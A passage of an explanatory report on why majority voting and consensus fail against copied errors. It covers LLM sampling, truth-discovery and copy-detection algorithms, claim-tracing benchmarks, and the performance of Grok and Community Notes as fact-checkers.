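The table shows the first rule's results at the higher temperature. Each cell gives the average accuracy of a single answer, then the accuracy of a majority vote of 25 answers, both in per cent.

| Model | Expert questions | General facts | Common sense | Later events |
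|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 27 → 29 | 61 → 61 | not reported | 53 → 54 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 10 → 12 | 74 → 80 | 63 → 39 | 50 → 49 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 12 → 9 | 80 → 80 | 65 → 41 | 49 → 45 |
| Qwen3 32B | 28 → 25 | 75 → 77 | 52 → 28 | 50 → 50 |
| Qwen3 235B | 21 → 20 | 70 → 70 | 76 → 77 | 52 → 52 |

No rule consistently beat a single answer, and pooling all five models' answers into 125 votes did not change this. On later events every rule performed at chance, as expected, because voting cannot recover the result of an event that none of the models has information about.

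Repeated answers from one model are a poor substitute for separate voters. Changing the temperature reversed the majority in only 2.9% of the 1,575 question-model pairs. By the earlier formula for dependent estimates, 25 sources with an error correlation of 0.9 are equivalent to about 1.1 independent ones.

The drops on common sense look implausibly large, and part of them may come from how the researchers extracted or scored the answers. For voting to cut accuracy from 63% to 39%, the model's answers would have to be quite evenly split on many questions. Changing the temperature should then have reversed many of those majorities, but on this set it reversed only 1.5%.

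The other results support a narrower conclusion than the paper's title. With 100 questions, the margin of error is often eight to ten points either way, so the experiment could easily have missed a gain of two or three. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues regard yes-or-no questions as the most favourable case for voting, but this is doubtful because every wrong vote on such a question goes to the same answer. Wrong answers to an open question can scatter, letting the right one win with a minority of votes. The models are also open ones, well behind today's best. *Truthfulness Does Not Scale Like Reasoning*, the version published at the machine-learning conference ICML, reaches the same conclusion in milder terms: polling usually does not make answers more truthful.

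### The surprisingly popular answer

The last of the five rules was the most promising, because it can pick the correct answer when the majority is wrong. Prelec, Seung and McCoy proposed it in 2017 for groups of people. Each person answers a question and also predicts how everyone else will answer. The rule picks the answer that gets more votes than people predicted.

Denisov-Blanch and colleagues illustrate it with the question of whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania. (The capital is Harrisburg.) Suppose 80% of people wrongly say yes and expect 95% of the group to agree with them. The other 20% know the answer, and also know that most people will get it wrong, so they predict 80% for yes. The average prediction for yes is

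$$0.8 \times 95\% + 0.2 \times 80\% = 92\%.$$

"No" gets 20% of the votes, more than the predicted 8%, so it is surprisingly popular and the rule picks it. A majority vote would have picked Philadelphia, because 80% say yes.

The rule works because informed people know both the answer and the common mistake. Some texts contain both. A report that "nine people died, not 12 as first reported" gives a figure and implies that other reports will say 12. But people who are wrong can also believe they know the answer and the common mistake. Suppose 10% of a group think that a moon landing was staged and know that only 10% agree, while the other 90% expect just 2% to think so. The average prediction is 2.8% and the actual share is 10%, so the rule selects "staged" as the answer. The rule cannot distinguish people with inside knowledge from people who only think they have it. It would also have favored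 the story about the decimal point in spinach research, since everyone who told that story also described what most people supposedly believed.

A language model's answers rarely include the informed minority that the rule relies on. All 25 answers from one model come from the same weights, so no answer draws on knowledge that the others lack. If a model answers yes 80% of the time and predicts that 75% of answers will be yes, the rule picks yes. If it predicts 85%, the rule picks no. A small error in the prediction can therefore change the result.

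On the 35 expert questions, the reverse of the rule, which picks the answer that is less popular than predicted, was right 80% of the time. That is 28 questions. This does not mean that models secretly know the answers. The makers of Humanity's Last Exam kept questions that leading models of the time had failed, so a yes-or-no question got in because models tended to choose the wrong side. Almost any rule that follows the models' opinion should do badly on such questions, and its reverse should do well. Reversing a single model's plain majority vote would have scored between 71% and 91%. On the other sets, the reversed rule did no better than chance. A user facing a new question has no way of knowing whether it belongs to a set like the exam, so neither version of the rule is safe to use. (An appendix to the paper credits the ordinary rule with large gains on the exam, but the results for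 individual models show none.)

### Why different models make the same mistakes

Pooling several models would help more if their errors were unrelated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, using two sets of results that cover 349 and 71 models. Pairs of models often gave the same wrong answer, and more accurate models did so more often. Two related Llama models agreed on 97% of the questions that both got wrong. Google's text-unicorn and a model from the company Writer agreed on 99.87% of theirs, although neither company has stated any connection between the two models.

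More accurate models may share more errors partly because they no longer make the easily avoided ones, which vary from model to model. Their remaining errors include those on questions where the available text misleads all the models, and perhaps some where the test's own answer is wrong. Whatever the cause, replacing weaker models with stronger ones in a majority vote makes each vote more accurate but the votes less independent.

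Denisov-Blanch and colleagues tried to find out whether shared knowledge is the only cause. They generated 10,000 strings of 32 random characters, showed each one to several models, and told them to choose A, B, C or D. No choice is correct, so knowledge cannot explain any agreement. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which removes the agreement that two models would reach by chance given how often each picks each letter. Some pairs of models had a kappa well above zero, and the highest was 0.35. If both models chose the four letters equally often, they would agree on 25% of the strings by chance, and a kappa of 0.35 would mean agreement on

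$$25\% + 0.35 \times 75\% \approx 51\%.$$

Models therefore respond to the same meaningless string in similar ways, perhaps because the same characters lead them to favour the same letter, so shared knowledge is not the whole explanation for the correlation. The paper attributes the correlation to shared biases instead of shared knowledge, but a test on random strings cannot establish this for questions about facts. When two models both say that 12 people died in the fire, the reprints they trained on are a simpler explanation than a shared preference for certain letters.

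### What disagreement reveals

Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, though his birthday is in autumn. When they asked three chatbots for the title of his dissertation, they got three different wrong titles. A user who repeated either question would soon have noticed that the models were guessing.

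These errors vary because the models have little text to draw on. Kalai and colleagues estimate that if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, a pretrained model will get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. With a false consensus, the model has instead seen the wrong answer many times, so it gives that answer each time, and so do other models trained on the same text.

Disagreement is a good reason to look something up or abstain, but models that agree may all be right or may share the same mistake. In Hu's tests, the amount of disagreement between repeated answers had an AUROC of about 0.71, and taking up to 24 samples did not improve it. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that models predict each other's votes much better than they judge whether an answer is correct. They suggest using predicted consensus to flag questions that need a search or a human. But models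 also agree on most questions they get right, so a system that treated agreement as a warning would send nearly everything for checking. It would need another sign of risk, such as a very recent event or reports that all belong to one copy chain.

### When several models do better than one

Pooling looks better in some experiments. In *Wisdom of the Machines*, Talebirad, Parsaee and colleagues (2026) asked three models available in mid-2025 to estimate people's weights, the weights of small objects and the prices of products from photographs. The median of the three models' estimates was closer to the truth than 68% of individual estimates. An estimate picked at random would be closer than about half of them, and the paper cites 65% for human crowds.

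Numerical estimates can be too high or too low, so the errors of different models can cancel out, as when two models underestimated a person's weight and a third overestimated it. On a yes-or-no question, wrong answers can't offset each other this way. Yet the two studies agree about repeated sampling, since Talebirad and colleagues also found no significant benefit from varying the temperature of a single model. Their gain came from using models with different biases. The median for the fire would still be 12, because every model has learned that figure.

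Another option is to let the models confer. Hu cites several studies in which debate between models improved accuracy, and others in which it only matched a single well-prompted model or entrenched an error. His own experiments suggest when each outcome occurs. In them, a model answered a multiple-choice question, was shown how many of its peers had chosen another answer, and could then revise its own. Qwen2.5 7B correctly answered that an ice cube melts in a hand because heat flows from the hand to the ice, but switched to the reverse after being shown that three peers had chosen it.

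In groups, the outcome depended on where the models started.

| Test | Final answer right when most started right | Final answer right when most started wrong |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 71–100% | 0–32% |
| ARC (school science) | 94–100% | 0–36% |

Increasing the group from 6 to 24 models made no difference, and mixed groups scored 60–66% on TruthfulQA, below the 71–77% of their best member. The tipping point came when about 36–39% of the group started with the right answer. This is less than a majority vote would require, probably because the other models can be divided among several wrong answers to a multiple-choice question.

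Hu points out that a model that could accept good corrections and refuse bad ones would already know whether its first answer was correct, since a revision is bad exactly when the original answer was right. In his simulation, a filter needed an AUROC of about 0.96 to prevent groups from settling on shared errors, and the models' own signals reached at most 0.89. Adjusting the models' internal activations changed how often they revised, but good and bad revisions increased or decreased together.

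These were open models with at most 72 billion weights, and the peers supplied only a count of votes. A debate in which one model produces the coroner's report is different because it gives the others new evidence to read. Hu likewise concludes that adding information before a revision helps more than filtering afterwards. Peers who were unanimously wrong caused about 2.2 times as many bad revisions as a divided panel.

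### Why repeated attempts work in mathematics

Repeated attempts are most useful when something can check each one. If a model solves a problem correctly 10% of the time and its attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 25 attempts succeeds is

$$1 - 0.9^{25} \approx 93\%.$$

If only one of 25 attempted proofs is correct, a proof checker can find it and reject the other 24, however many of them agree. A majority vote would probably miss the correct one. Developers can check code in a similar way by running each version to see whether it passes the tests.

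Denisov-Blanch and colleagues attribute the success of repeated sampling in mathematics to such checkers. Plain voting can also help there, because a problem with a numerical answer has many possible wrong answers. If 30% of attempts give the right number and the other 70% are spread evenly over ten wrong ones, the right number wins with 30% of the votes against 7% for each wrong one. The truth had the same advantage in Krestnikov's training experiments when errors were random.

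Majority voting loses its advantage when a mistake is common. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues drew 200 answers to each of 128 competition problems from the MATH dataset. Depending on the model, the most frequent answer was wrong on 4% to 26% of the problems. In those cases, a single answer accounted for 65% to 87% of the wrong answers. When several models failed on the same problem, they gave the same wrong answer 53% of the time. A checker would still reject that answer, but it could select the right one only if at least one attempt had produced it.

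## Methods that trace claims and weigh sources

A system can examine who makes each claim, how often they have been right about other things and how they came to know it, even for facts such as the death toll of a fire, which no program can check the way a proof checker checks a proof. Database researchers began to automate the first two steps in the late 2000s, when they wanted to merge data from websites that disagreed about facts such as who wrote a book. Copied errors defeated the simplest of their algorithms and also affect today's language models and search agents.

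### Truth discovery

Truth discovery algorithms estimate which claims are true and which sources are reliable at the same time. An early one is TruthFinder, which Yin, Han and Yu (2008) presented in *Truth Discovery with Multiple Conflicting Information Providers on the Web*. It treats a claim as probably true if reliable sources make it, and a source as reliable if its claims are probably true. To get out of this circle, it starts with a guess:

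1. Give every source the same trust.
2. Score each claim by the trust of the sources that make it.
3. Set each source's trust to the average score of its claims.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle, then pick the highest-scoring answer to each question.

In the simplest version, a source's trust $t$ is the probability that its claims are right. If sources err independently, a claim is wrong only if all its sources are wrong, so its score is

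$$1 - \prod_{s} (1 - t_s).$$

Suppose that five websites describe the fire, and that the building really had six storeys and opened in 1931.

| | Site A | Site B | Site C | Site D | Site E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 9 | 9 | 12 | 12 | no answer |
| Storeys | 6 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 6 |
| Year opened | 1931 | 1931 | 1931 | 1913 | 1931 |

A vote on the death toll is a tie. With a starting trust of 0.5, the first round also gives both figures the same score, $1 - 0.5^2 = 0.75$. But A and B agree with E about the building, while C and D each give an answer that no other source gives. A and B therefore gain more trust, and the second round breaks the tie in favor of their figure.

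| | Start | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in A and B | 0.50 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| Trust in C | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.87 |
| Trust in D | 0.50 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Trust in E | 0.50 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Score of "9 dead" | | 0.75 | 0.98 |
| Score of "12 dead" | | 0.75 | 0.89 |

The scores are in the right order but make poor probabilities, since 9 and 12 cannot both be likely. The formula ignores the sources that give a different answer. The full algorithm, set out step by step in *Truth Discovery Algorithms* (Waguih and Berti-Équille, 2014), adds a damping factor to reduce the scores and lets similar claims support each other.

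Suppose one group runs C, D and E and publishes the same false answers on all three: 12 deaths, seven storeys and 1913. In the first round, each false answer scores 0.875 and each true one 0.75. After the second round, the three false sites have a trust of 0.998, the two honest ones have 0.94, and the algorithm has picked the false answer to every question. On a new question that only A and C answered, it would pick C's answer, so the group's majority on three questions would help it on subjects where it has no majority. Damping would shrink these numbers but not change their order.

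In *Latent Credibility Analysis*, Pasternack and Roth call algorithms of this kind "transitive voting systems" because votes pass from sources to claims and back. These algorithms use no information from outside the corpus, so they can only amplify the agreement already in it.

### Inferring copying from shared errors

An algorithm could ignore copies if it knew which sites were copying, but sites often copy without saying so. *Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) showed how to infer copying from the answers themselves. If two sites share an unusual mistake, one probably copied the other or both copied a third, whereas two sites that share a true answer may have found it independently.

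Suppose that a site's own answers are wrong 20% of the time, that every question has 100 equally likely wrong answers, and that a copier takes 80% of its answers from the other site.

| On one question, the two sites | If independent | If one copies | Effect on the odds of copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the true answer | 64% | 76.8% | × 1.2 |
| Give the same false answer | 0.04% | 16% | × 400 |
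| Give different answers | 36% | 7.2% | × 0.2 |

Two independent sites make the same mistake with probability $0.2 \times 0.2 / 100$, or on one question in 2,500. If one copies the other, they make the same mistake on about one question in six.

Suppose 20% of pairs of sites involve copying, and two sites have answered the same ten questions. If they share seven true answers and differ on the other three, the probability of copying is about 0.7%. If one of the seven shared answers is false, the probability rises to about 70%.

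The factor of 400 applies only when mistakes are rare and scattered. A yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer, so sharing it multiplies the odds of copying by just 4.2. Popular misconceptions and outdated facts are also weak evidence of copying, because many people make these mistakes independently. If forty reporters each mistook three injured people for dead, they would all arrive at the figure 12, and the basic formula would wrongly indicate that they had copied.

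Detecting a shared mistake requires an estimate of which answers are false, but that estimate depends on who copied. Dong and colleagues again solve this by repeating both estimates. In their example, five websites list the employers of five researchers. The first site is right about all five. The third is wrong about three, and the fourth and fifth copy it with a few changes. TruthFinder accepts all of the third site's answers. The new algorithm initially assigns a probability of 87% to copying between the first and second sites too, because they share three answers. Once its provisional results mark those three answers as true, the probability drops to 18%, while it stays at 97% or more among the last three sites. The algorithm then counts a probable copier as only a fraction of a vote. On one disputed employer, the last three sites count as 1.25 votes and the first two as 1.85. The algorithm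 gets four of the five employers right, and all five when it also weighs each site's accuracy.

The method works here because the first two sites sometimes disagree. In the fire example with three colluding sites, A and B agree on everything, so they look like copiers too. If the first copier in each group counts as 0.2 of a vote and the second as 0.04, the true answers get 1.2 votes and the false ones 1.24. A third honest site would only produce a tie, because it would look like another copier and add 0.04 of a vote.

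In simulations by Dong and colleagues, attackers trying to falsify one answer were hardest to catch when they copied most of their other answers from an accurate site. Against 25 ordinary sources, even 1,000 attackers failed if they copied all their other answers from one site. Six succeeded if they copied only half and chose the rest at random, and four succeeded if they copied 80% from a site that was otherwise always right. To falsify five answers, this last kind of attacker needed a group of more than 700. A group with a good record that lies about one fire therefore has a fair chance of success.

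The researchers also tested their method on 24,364 listings from 877 online bookshops, which often disagreed about who had written a book. They checked the results against the covers of 100 books.

| Method | Author lists correct |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 71% |
| Weighing shops by accuracy only | 79% |
| Discounting copies only | 83% |
| Both | 87% |
| Both, with support between similar names | 89% |
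| TruthFinder | 83% |

Weighing sources by accuracy without checking for copying helped with the bookshops, but in simulated collections where 80% of the sources were copiers, it found fewer true answers than a majority vote. Waguih and Berti-Équille later compared twelve truth discovery algorithms and found that none was consistently best, so a developer can't simply adopt the one with the highest published score.

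The 2026 detectors described earlier look for copied wording or repeated names and numbers within a report, so they miss connections between sites when every article is freshly written. Shared errors can reveal these connections. But this method requires many comparable claims from the same two sites, and a new website with one story about a fire has not made enough.

### Rating a site by its facts

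Google researchers applied the same idea to the whole web. *Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2015) rated a site by the share of its factual claims that were correct, instead of by how many other pages linked to it. Sixteen programs extracted 2.8 billion simple claims, such as a person's nationality, from web pages. These programs misread pages more often than the pages were wrong, so the method estimated separately whether a page made a claim and whether the claim was true. It scored 119 million pages.

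The method needs a source of correct facts. By default it uses agreement across the web, as TruthFinder did. It can also start from Freebase, a large public database, by first checking how many of each site's claims Freebase confirms. Starting from Freebase roughly halved the average squared error of the estimated probabilities, from 0.105 to 0.054. However, Freebase also supplied much of the set of answers used to score the test, so the improvement on facts that Freebase lacks may have been smaller.

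Freebase gave the method a starting point outside the loop, but someone had to compile it, and it could cover only facts people had already settled, so it would have had no entry for the fire on the first morning. The newspapers that reprinted the figure of 12 would also have scored well, since most of what they print is correct. The researchers noted that some sites scrape their content from others and nobody could yet detect this across billions of pages. A propaganda site could therefore copy an encyclopedia to earn a high score before publishing its first false story.

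### Following a claim to the first document

Journalists and historians check a claim by asking where it came from. Many newsrooms will not publish a sensitive claim until two sources have confirmed it independently. A checker can also follow citations back to the first document, date the information and look for someone who could have observed the fact. Each of these steps helps with the fire but can fail when used alone.

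| Step | What it finds for the fire | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Require two independent sources | The 41 reports of 12 deaths have one source, the agency's reporter | The coroner is also one source, so the rule would hold back the correct figure too |
| Follow citations to the first document | The reprints lead to the wire story, which relied on a few witnesses | The trail may end at a text that cites nothing, as it did with the spinach story |
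| Date the information | The witnesses spoke on the first morning, and the coroner reported weeks later | A later text may be worse informed, as the fake Bondi article was |
| Prefer whoever could observe the fact | The coroner could examine every body | The best-placed observer may have a reason to lie, such as an owner who had locked the exits |

The last step settles the death toll because the coroner had better evidence than anyone at the scene. Under the reliabilities assumed earlier, two independent reporters who agreed on 12 would multiply the odds of that figure by about 3.5, while the coroner's finding alone divides them by 19. A strict two-source rule doesn't account for this difference. It works best against a single careless or dishonest informant, but it is a poor substitute for checking how each source got its information.

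Checking the date of a report can expose old news that has been mistaken for new. In *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues mention the "second bankruptcy" of United Airlines, a false report from 2008. It began when an article about the airline's real bankruptcy in 2002 resurfaced and readers took it for news. The original article was accurate and came from a reputable newspaper, so checking the publisher would not have exposed the error.

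### Can models trace a claim?

In *LaunderBench*, Jiao, Liao and Sun (2026) tested whether models notice that several pages depend on one weak source. They wrote 100 scenarios about invented subjects, each with five pages. In one, every page says that a place called Veramoor was founded in 1204, but the citations all lead back to an anonymous forum post whose author admits to guessing. For 96 of the scenarios, they also wrote a version in which at least two independent primary records supported the claim. They counted how often a model presented the claim as established.

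In a second test, every page used the same neutral style and contained no admission of guesswork. Only the citations showed whether the pages shared one origin or had two. The table gives the percentage of claims that a selection of the twelve models treated as established.

| Model | Weak origin | Independent records | Neutral pages, one origin | Neutral pages, two origins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
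| GPT-4o-mini | 96% | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| GPT-4.1 | 62% | 100% | 89% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 29% | 100% | 98% | 98% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2% | 100% | 68% | 75% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0% | 79% | 53% | 62% |
| o3 | 5% | 100% | 12% | 71% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 96% | 4% | 93% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 92% | 0% | 50% |

Haiku and Sonnet did very well in the first test, but mostly because they were reacting to the forum author's admission. Without it, they accepted most claims that had a single origin. Only GPT-5.5, o3 and Opus changed their answers sharply when nothing but the citations changed. The forty reprints of the wire story resemble the neutral pages because none of them contains an admission that the count was rough.

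Asking the model to trace a claim was enough to stop GPT-4.1-mini from accepting weak claims, but not GPT-4o-mini. GPT-4o-mini accepted 22 of 30 weak claims when it had a full map of the citations, six when the researchers listed the pages at the end of each citation trail, and none when they told it what kind of source the claim was based on. It therefore failed more often to use a claim's origin in its answer than to find that origin.

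This matters for research agents, in which one model often reads the sources and another writes the report. When Jiao and colleagues asked GPT-4o directly, it recognised 97 of the 100 weak claims. But when it wrote a summary and then answered from that summary alone, it presented 76 of them as established. Attaching its own verdict to the summary as a separate label reduced that number to three. With correct labels from Opus, four cheaper OpenAI models accepted all of the well-supported claims and none of the weak ones.

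The writing models follow wrong labels as closely as correct ones. When a deliberately weak checker wrongly labelled claims as independently supported, the models accepted 159 of 164. An early mistake can therefore carry into every later report, so developers should test the checker on both weak and well-supported claims.

Stricter models also reject some good claims. Sonnet accepted only 79% of the claims with independent records, partly because the researchers had used placeholder web addresses that looked suspicious. With a more neutral prompt, it accepted 94 of the 96. Opus declined to endorse half of the neutral claims with two origins, though caution is reasonable here because two unfamiliar pages may be thin evidence.

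### Search agents on the live web

The LaunderBench pages stated which page cited which, but real websites often don't, so an agent on the live web has to find a claim's origin before judging it. Searching longer does not always help. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) evaluated research reports by 14 models and found that they usually linked to working, relevant pages, but the facts attached to those links were less reliable. As the models searched more deeply, factual accuracy fell while the links looked as good as before, so a reader who checked only that the links worked would not have noticed the decline.

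Agents may also stop at the wrong source. *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities* (2026) cites an earlier test, DeepHalluBench, in which agents favoured evidence they found early or repeatedly. In the fire example, that evidence would usually be a reprint. *VeriTrace* (2026) describes an agent that scores its sources for quality and records where they disagree. Its developers acknowledge that early search results can still bias it, that citations can differ from what their sources state, and that this kind of research takes more computation than generating a single answer.

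Benchmarks have begun to reward tracing claims to their sources. The reference answers in *DeepWeb-Bench* (2026) give priority to the two highest grades of evidence and record whether independent sources agree, whether they disagree, or whether there is only one. But *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey from August, found no benchmark that checks the whole chain from a claim to its citation, the cited passage and the reliability of the source. There is therefore good evidence that some models can use a chain of citations when they have one, but much less evidence about how often agents find the right chain themselves.

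### Source labels in training

Developers could also label each training document at the top with its source, such as "newspaper" or "official record". In the earlier example of 100 training texts, suppose that the 80 with the figure 12 are newspaper stories and the 20 with the figure 9 are official records. A model trained with the labels would learn to predict 12 after "newspaper" and 9 after "official record". A developer could then retrieve the minority answer by adding the "official record" label to a user's question.

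Without that addition, the model still needs a way to select which kind of source to follow. Dmitrii Krasheninnikov and colleagues showed in 2023 that models can learn to favour a label. They trained models on made-up definitions, each marked with one of two meaningless tags, and on questions and answers that agreed with the definitions under one tag and contradicted those under the other. When the models were later trained on new definitions, they made more use of those with the tag that had matched the answers. In the experiment with named authors described earlier, a model similarly extended an author's reliability to symbols that the author had never used.

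In both experiments, though, the researchers made the reliable source match the other training text. On the open web, that other text is the corpus consensus, so a model can learn to treat a label or a formal style as a sign of reliability just because the text carrying it agrees with the majority. Labels such as "reprint of an agency story" and "examined the bodies" would be more useful than "newspaper" because they describe how the author knew, but someone would have to trace the claim before writing them.

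### Showing the disagreement

A system that cannot tell which source is right can report that its sources disagree. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, measure whether an answer does this. Their method splits the answer into separate claims and has a language model label every retrieved document as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant to each claim. A claim is in conflict if at least one document supports it and at least one contradicts it. The first score is the share of claims in conflict. The second is the average, over all claims, of

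$$\frac{\text{contradicting documents}}{\text{supporting documents} + \text{contradicting documents}}.$$

Lower scores are better. A document counts as supporting a claim if it supports part of it, so an answer that describes both sides can avoid a conflict. Suppose a search returns nine reprints and the coroner's finding.

| Answer | Share of claims in conflict | Average ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 12 people died | 1 | 0.1 |
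| 9 people died | 1 | 0.9 |
| Most reports say 12, but the coroner found 9 | 0 | 0 |

The third answer does well on both scores if the method treats it as a single claim. But the false answer gets a much better ratio than the true one, because the ratio gives every document equal weight. The score therefore measures whether an answer reflects its documents, and a developer who used the ratio to choose between two one-sided answers would pick the one that more documents support.

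On 2,293 test items, the method detected 90% of the conflicts and wrongly flagged about 2% of the items without one. Telling models to write balanced reports made little difference to their scores. For GPT-5.4-Mini, the share of claims in conflict fell from 51% to 50%.

Liu and colleagues had more success when they showed a model the conflicts in its first answer and asked it to answer again. They tested this on the two-choice version of TruthfulQA, with ten Google results for each question. As a control, they asked the model to use the evidence carefully but didn't identify any conflicts.

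| Model | Search results only | Control prompt | With detected conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 84.9% | 86.8% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 84.2% | 84.5% | 85.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 82.6% | 83.9% | 85.0% |
| Qwen3 30B | 80.9% | 82.3% | 83.2% |

Every model improved, but the gain over the control prompt was at most 2.2 percentage points. Among the questions with a detected conflict, Gemini corrected 37 wrong answers and changed five right ones to wrong, while GPT-4.1-mini corrected 16 and changed eight to wrong. One of the answers changed to wrong was about chewing gum in Singapore. According to the answer key, only importing and selling it are illegal there. The model first answered correctly, then switched because several authoritative-looking pages said chewing it was also illegal.

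Showing the disagreement also takes time, about ten seconds per item in one run, and it works only when the search results disagree. If all ten results were reprints of the wire story, the method would find no conflict. When Liu and colleagues had gpt-oss-20b judge the trustworthiness of the documents first, its accuracy rose only from 85.0% to 85.2%, or about one more correct answer.

### Does weighing sources favour established institutions?

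A system that gives more weight to reputable sources may protect governments and large publishers from correction and drown out small outlets that are right. There is some evidence of this. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (2025) compared six AI search engines with two traditional ones on 55,936 questions. The AI engines favoured established, well-referenced sites, which may improve their citations but narrows what users see. They gave an average of only 4.3 links per answer, so users effectively never see the sites left out. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) found that AI agents preferred items from some sources even when the alternatives met the same requirements.

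A source's accuracy is different from its fame. In the Google study, Dong and colleagues checked 100 random sites with high accuracy scores by hand and judged 85 trustworthy. Only 20 of these 85 scored above 0.5 on PageRank, Google's link-based measure of popularity, scaled from 0 to 1. Of 15 well-known gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% for PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for accuracy. Similarly, in the bookshop data, a majority vote among the ten shops that others copied most was right on only 58% of the books, compared with 71% for a vote among all the shops. Rating sources by accuracy can therefore give careful, obscure sites more weight than careless, famous ones.

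This answers only part of the objection. A new or very small site has no record to rate, and the Google method could score only 5.6 million of 26 million websites. Its scores also depended on agreement with the rest of the web, so a site that was right before everyone else would have received a lower score.

Asking who could observe the fact helps with both problems, because it doesn't depend on the source's size or history. The coroner examined the bodies and so deserves more weight than the newspapers. A tenant who helped to identify the bodies would also deserve some weight, even if they posted from a social media account opened that day. A system that ranked government sources first, as the models in Schuster and colleagues' experiments tended to do, would get the death toll right for this fire. It could fail if the government owned the building and had reason to report fewer deaths.

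## How AI fact-checkers, moderators and arbiters perform in use

### Grok and Perplexity on X

Wack and Warren, in *Fact-check?*, studied 47,899 requests from January and February 2026 in which people asked Grok about a post using phrases such as "is this true". The median reply took 59 seconds. Only 30.4% of the replies named a source or gave a link, while 59.8% referred vaguely to reports or searches and 9.8% offered no support. Most users therefore could not trace the claim to its original source without searching for it themselves.

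Grok gave a verdict of true or false on 19,042 of the posts and judged 51.4% of them true. Other checkers rarely judge a post or claim to be true. In a collection of reports from 39 professional fact-checking organisations, 8% of the verdicts were "true". X's rules prevent Community Notes from displaying a note that calls a post accurate, and X displayed none of the 2,981 such notes that contributors had written on the posts in the study.

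The 51.4% figure is based on Grok's own verdicts, which may be wrong. Wack and Warren had Perplexity's search model judge a sample of the same posts. When it could reach a verdict, it agreed with 84% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 80% of its "false" ones. Both systems search much of the same web, so they may make the same mistakes.

Renault and colleagues, who counted the more than 1.5 million requests cited earlier, also compared Grok with three professional fact-checkers, whom they hired to rate 188 of the posts. *Fact-check?* reports that Grok-3 agreed with a fact-checker 57.9% of the time, and that the fact-checkers agreed with one another 59.3% of the time. With 188 posts, the margin of error is about seven points either way, so the two figures are indistinguishable. An earlier version of the study, *@Grok Is This True?*, used 100 posts and found a larger gap, with 54.5% for Grok and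 64.0% for the fact-checkers. More than half of the later narrowing came from lower agreement among the fact-checkers in the larger sample.

It is hard to say what agreement with fact-checkers proves when they disagree so much themselves. Suppose that every verdict is either true or false, that each fact-checker is right with probability $q$, and that they err independently. Two of them agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

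$$q^2 + (1-q)^2 = 0.593,$$

which gives $q \approx 0.72$. A checker who was never wrong would then agree with them only 72% of the time, and Grok's 57.9% would mean that it was right about 68% of the time. These are not measurements, since real ratings allow for shades such as "misleading", on which competent people can differ without disputing a fact. But they show that 57.9% agreement does not mean 42.1% errors.

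The assumption of independent errors matters more, since Grok and the fact-checkers would agree perfectly about the fire if they had all relied only on the forty reprints. Agreement measures whether Grok could stand in for another fact-checker, and on these posts it roughly could. To test how Grok handles a false consensus, researchers would need posts on which the facts came out later, so they could compare those facts with Grok's earlier answers.

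Asking a second chatbot gives some warning that an answer may be wrong. Grok and Perplexity agreed on 52.6% of the posts that both rated in 2025, and on 13.6% one said true and the other false. The averages also don't show how chatbots perform in harder conditions, such as the start of a war. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) found that Grok gave inaccurate and conflicting answers in the first days of that war. ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI* (2026) reports that manipulated content was far more plentiful and spread much further in the 2026 war with Iran than in earlier conflicts.

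*@Grok Is This True?* reports a survey experiment with 1,592 Americans in which AI fact-checks improved the accuracy of participants' beliefs about as much as professional fact-checks do in other studies. But when participants knew that an answer came from Grok, their reactions split along party lines. *Asking Grok* found that a Grok reply on X typically reaches only a small audience, so each one has a limited effect.

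### How Community Notes selects a note

Community Notes publishes notes slowly and in small numbers, but each one appears under the post for everyone to see, and people with different views must approve it first.

The system, then called Birdwatch, began by recommending a note if at least 84% of its ratings were "helpful". Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues (2022), in *Birdwatch*, explained why that was not good enough. A large group may approve a misleading note because it fits what they already believe, and other researchers had pointed out that organised raters could exploit the rule. The replacement predicts the rating that user $u$ will give note $n$ as

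$$\hat r_{un} = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n.$$

Here $\mu$ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and $i_u$ is the user's generosity. The product $f_u f_n$ is the part of the rating that the user's viewpoint explains. The remainder, $i_n$, is the note's own score. The algorithm is given no information about users' politics. It estimates all the numbers together from past ratings, and $f_u$ turns out to follow the left-right divide fairly closely.

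In a simplified case, all users are equally generous, $\mu$ is 0.2, and $f_u$ is 1 for one camp and −1 for the other. The score is then the average of the two camps' approval rates, minus 0.2.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| First camp | 90 raters, 90% say helpful | 50 raters, 70% say helpful |
| Second camp | 10 raters, 10% say helpful | 50 raters, 70% say helpful |
| All raters | 82% say helpful | 70% say helpful |
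| Score $i_n$ | 0.30 | 0.50 |

Note A would win a vote, but only Note B passes the threshold, which Laprevotte (2026) gives as 0.40 in *Needs More Ratings*. The calculation does not depend on the size of each camp, so recruiting another thousand raters from the first camp would not help Note A.

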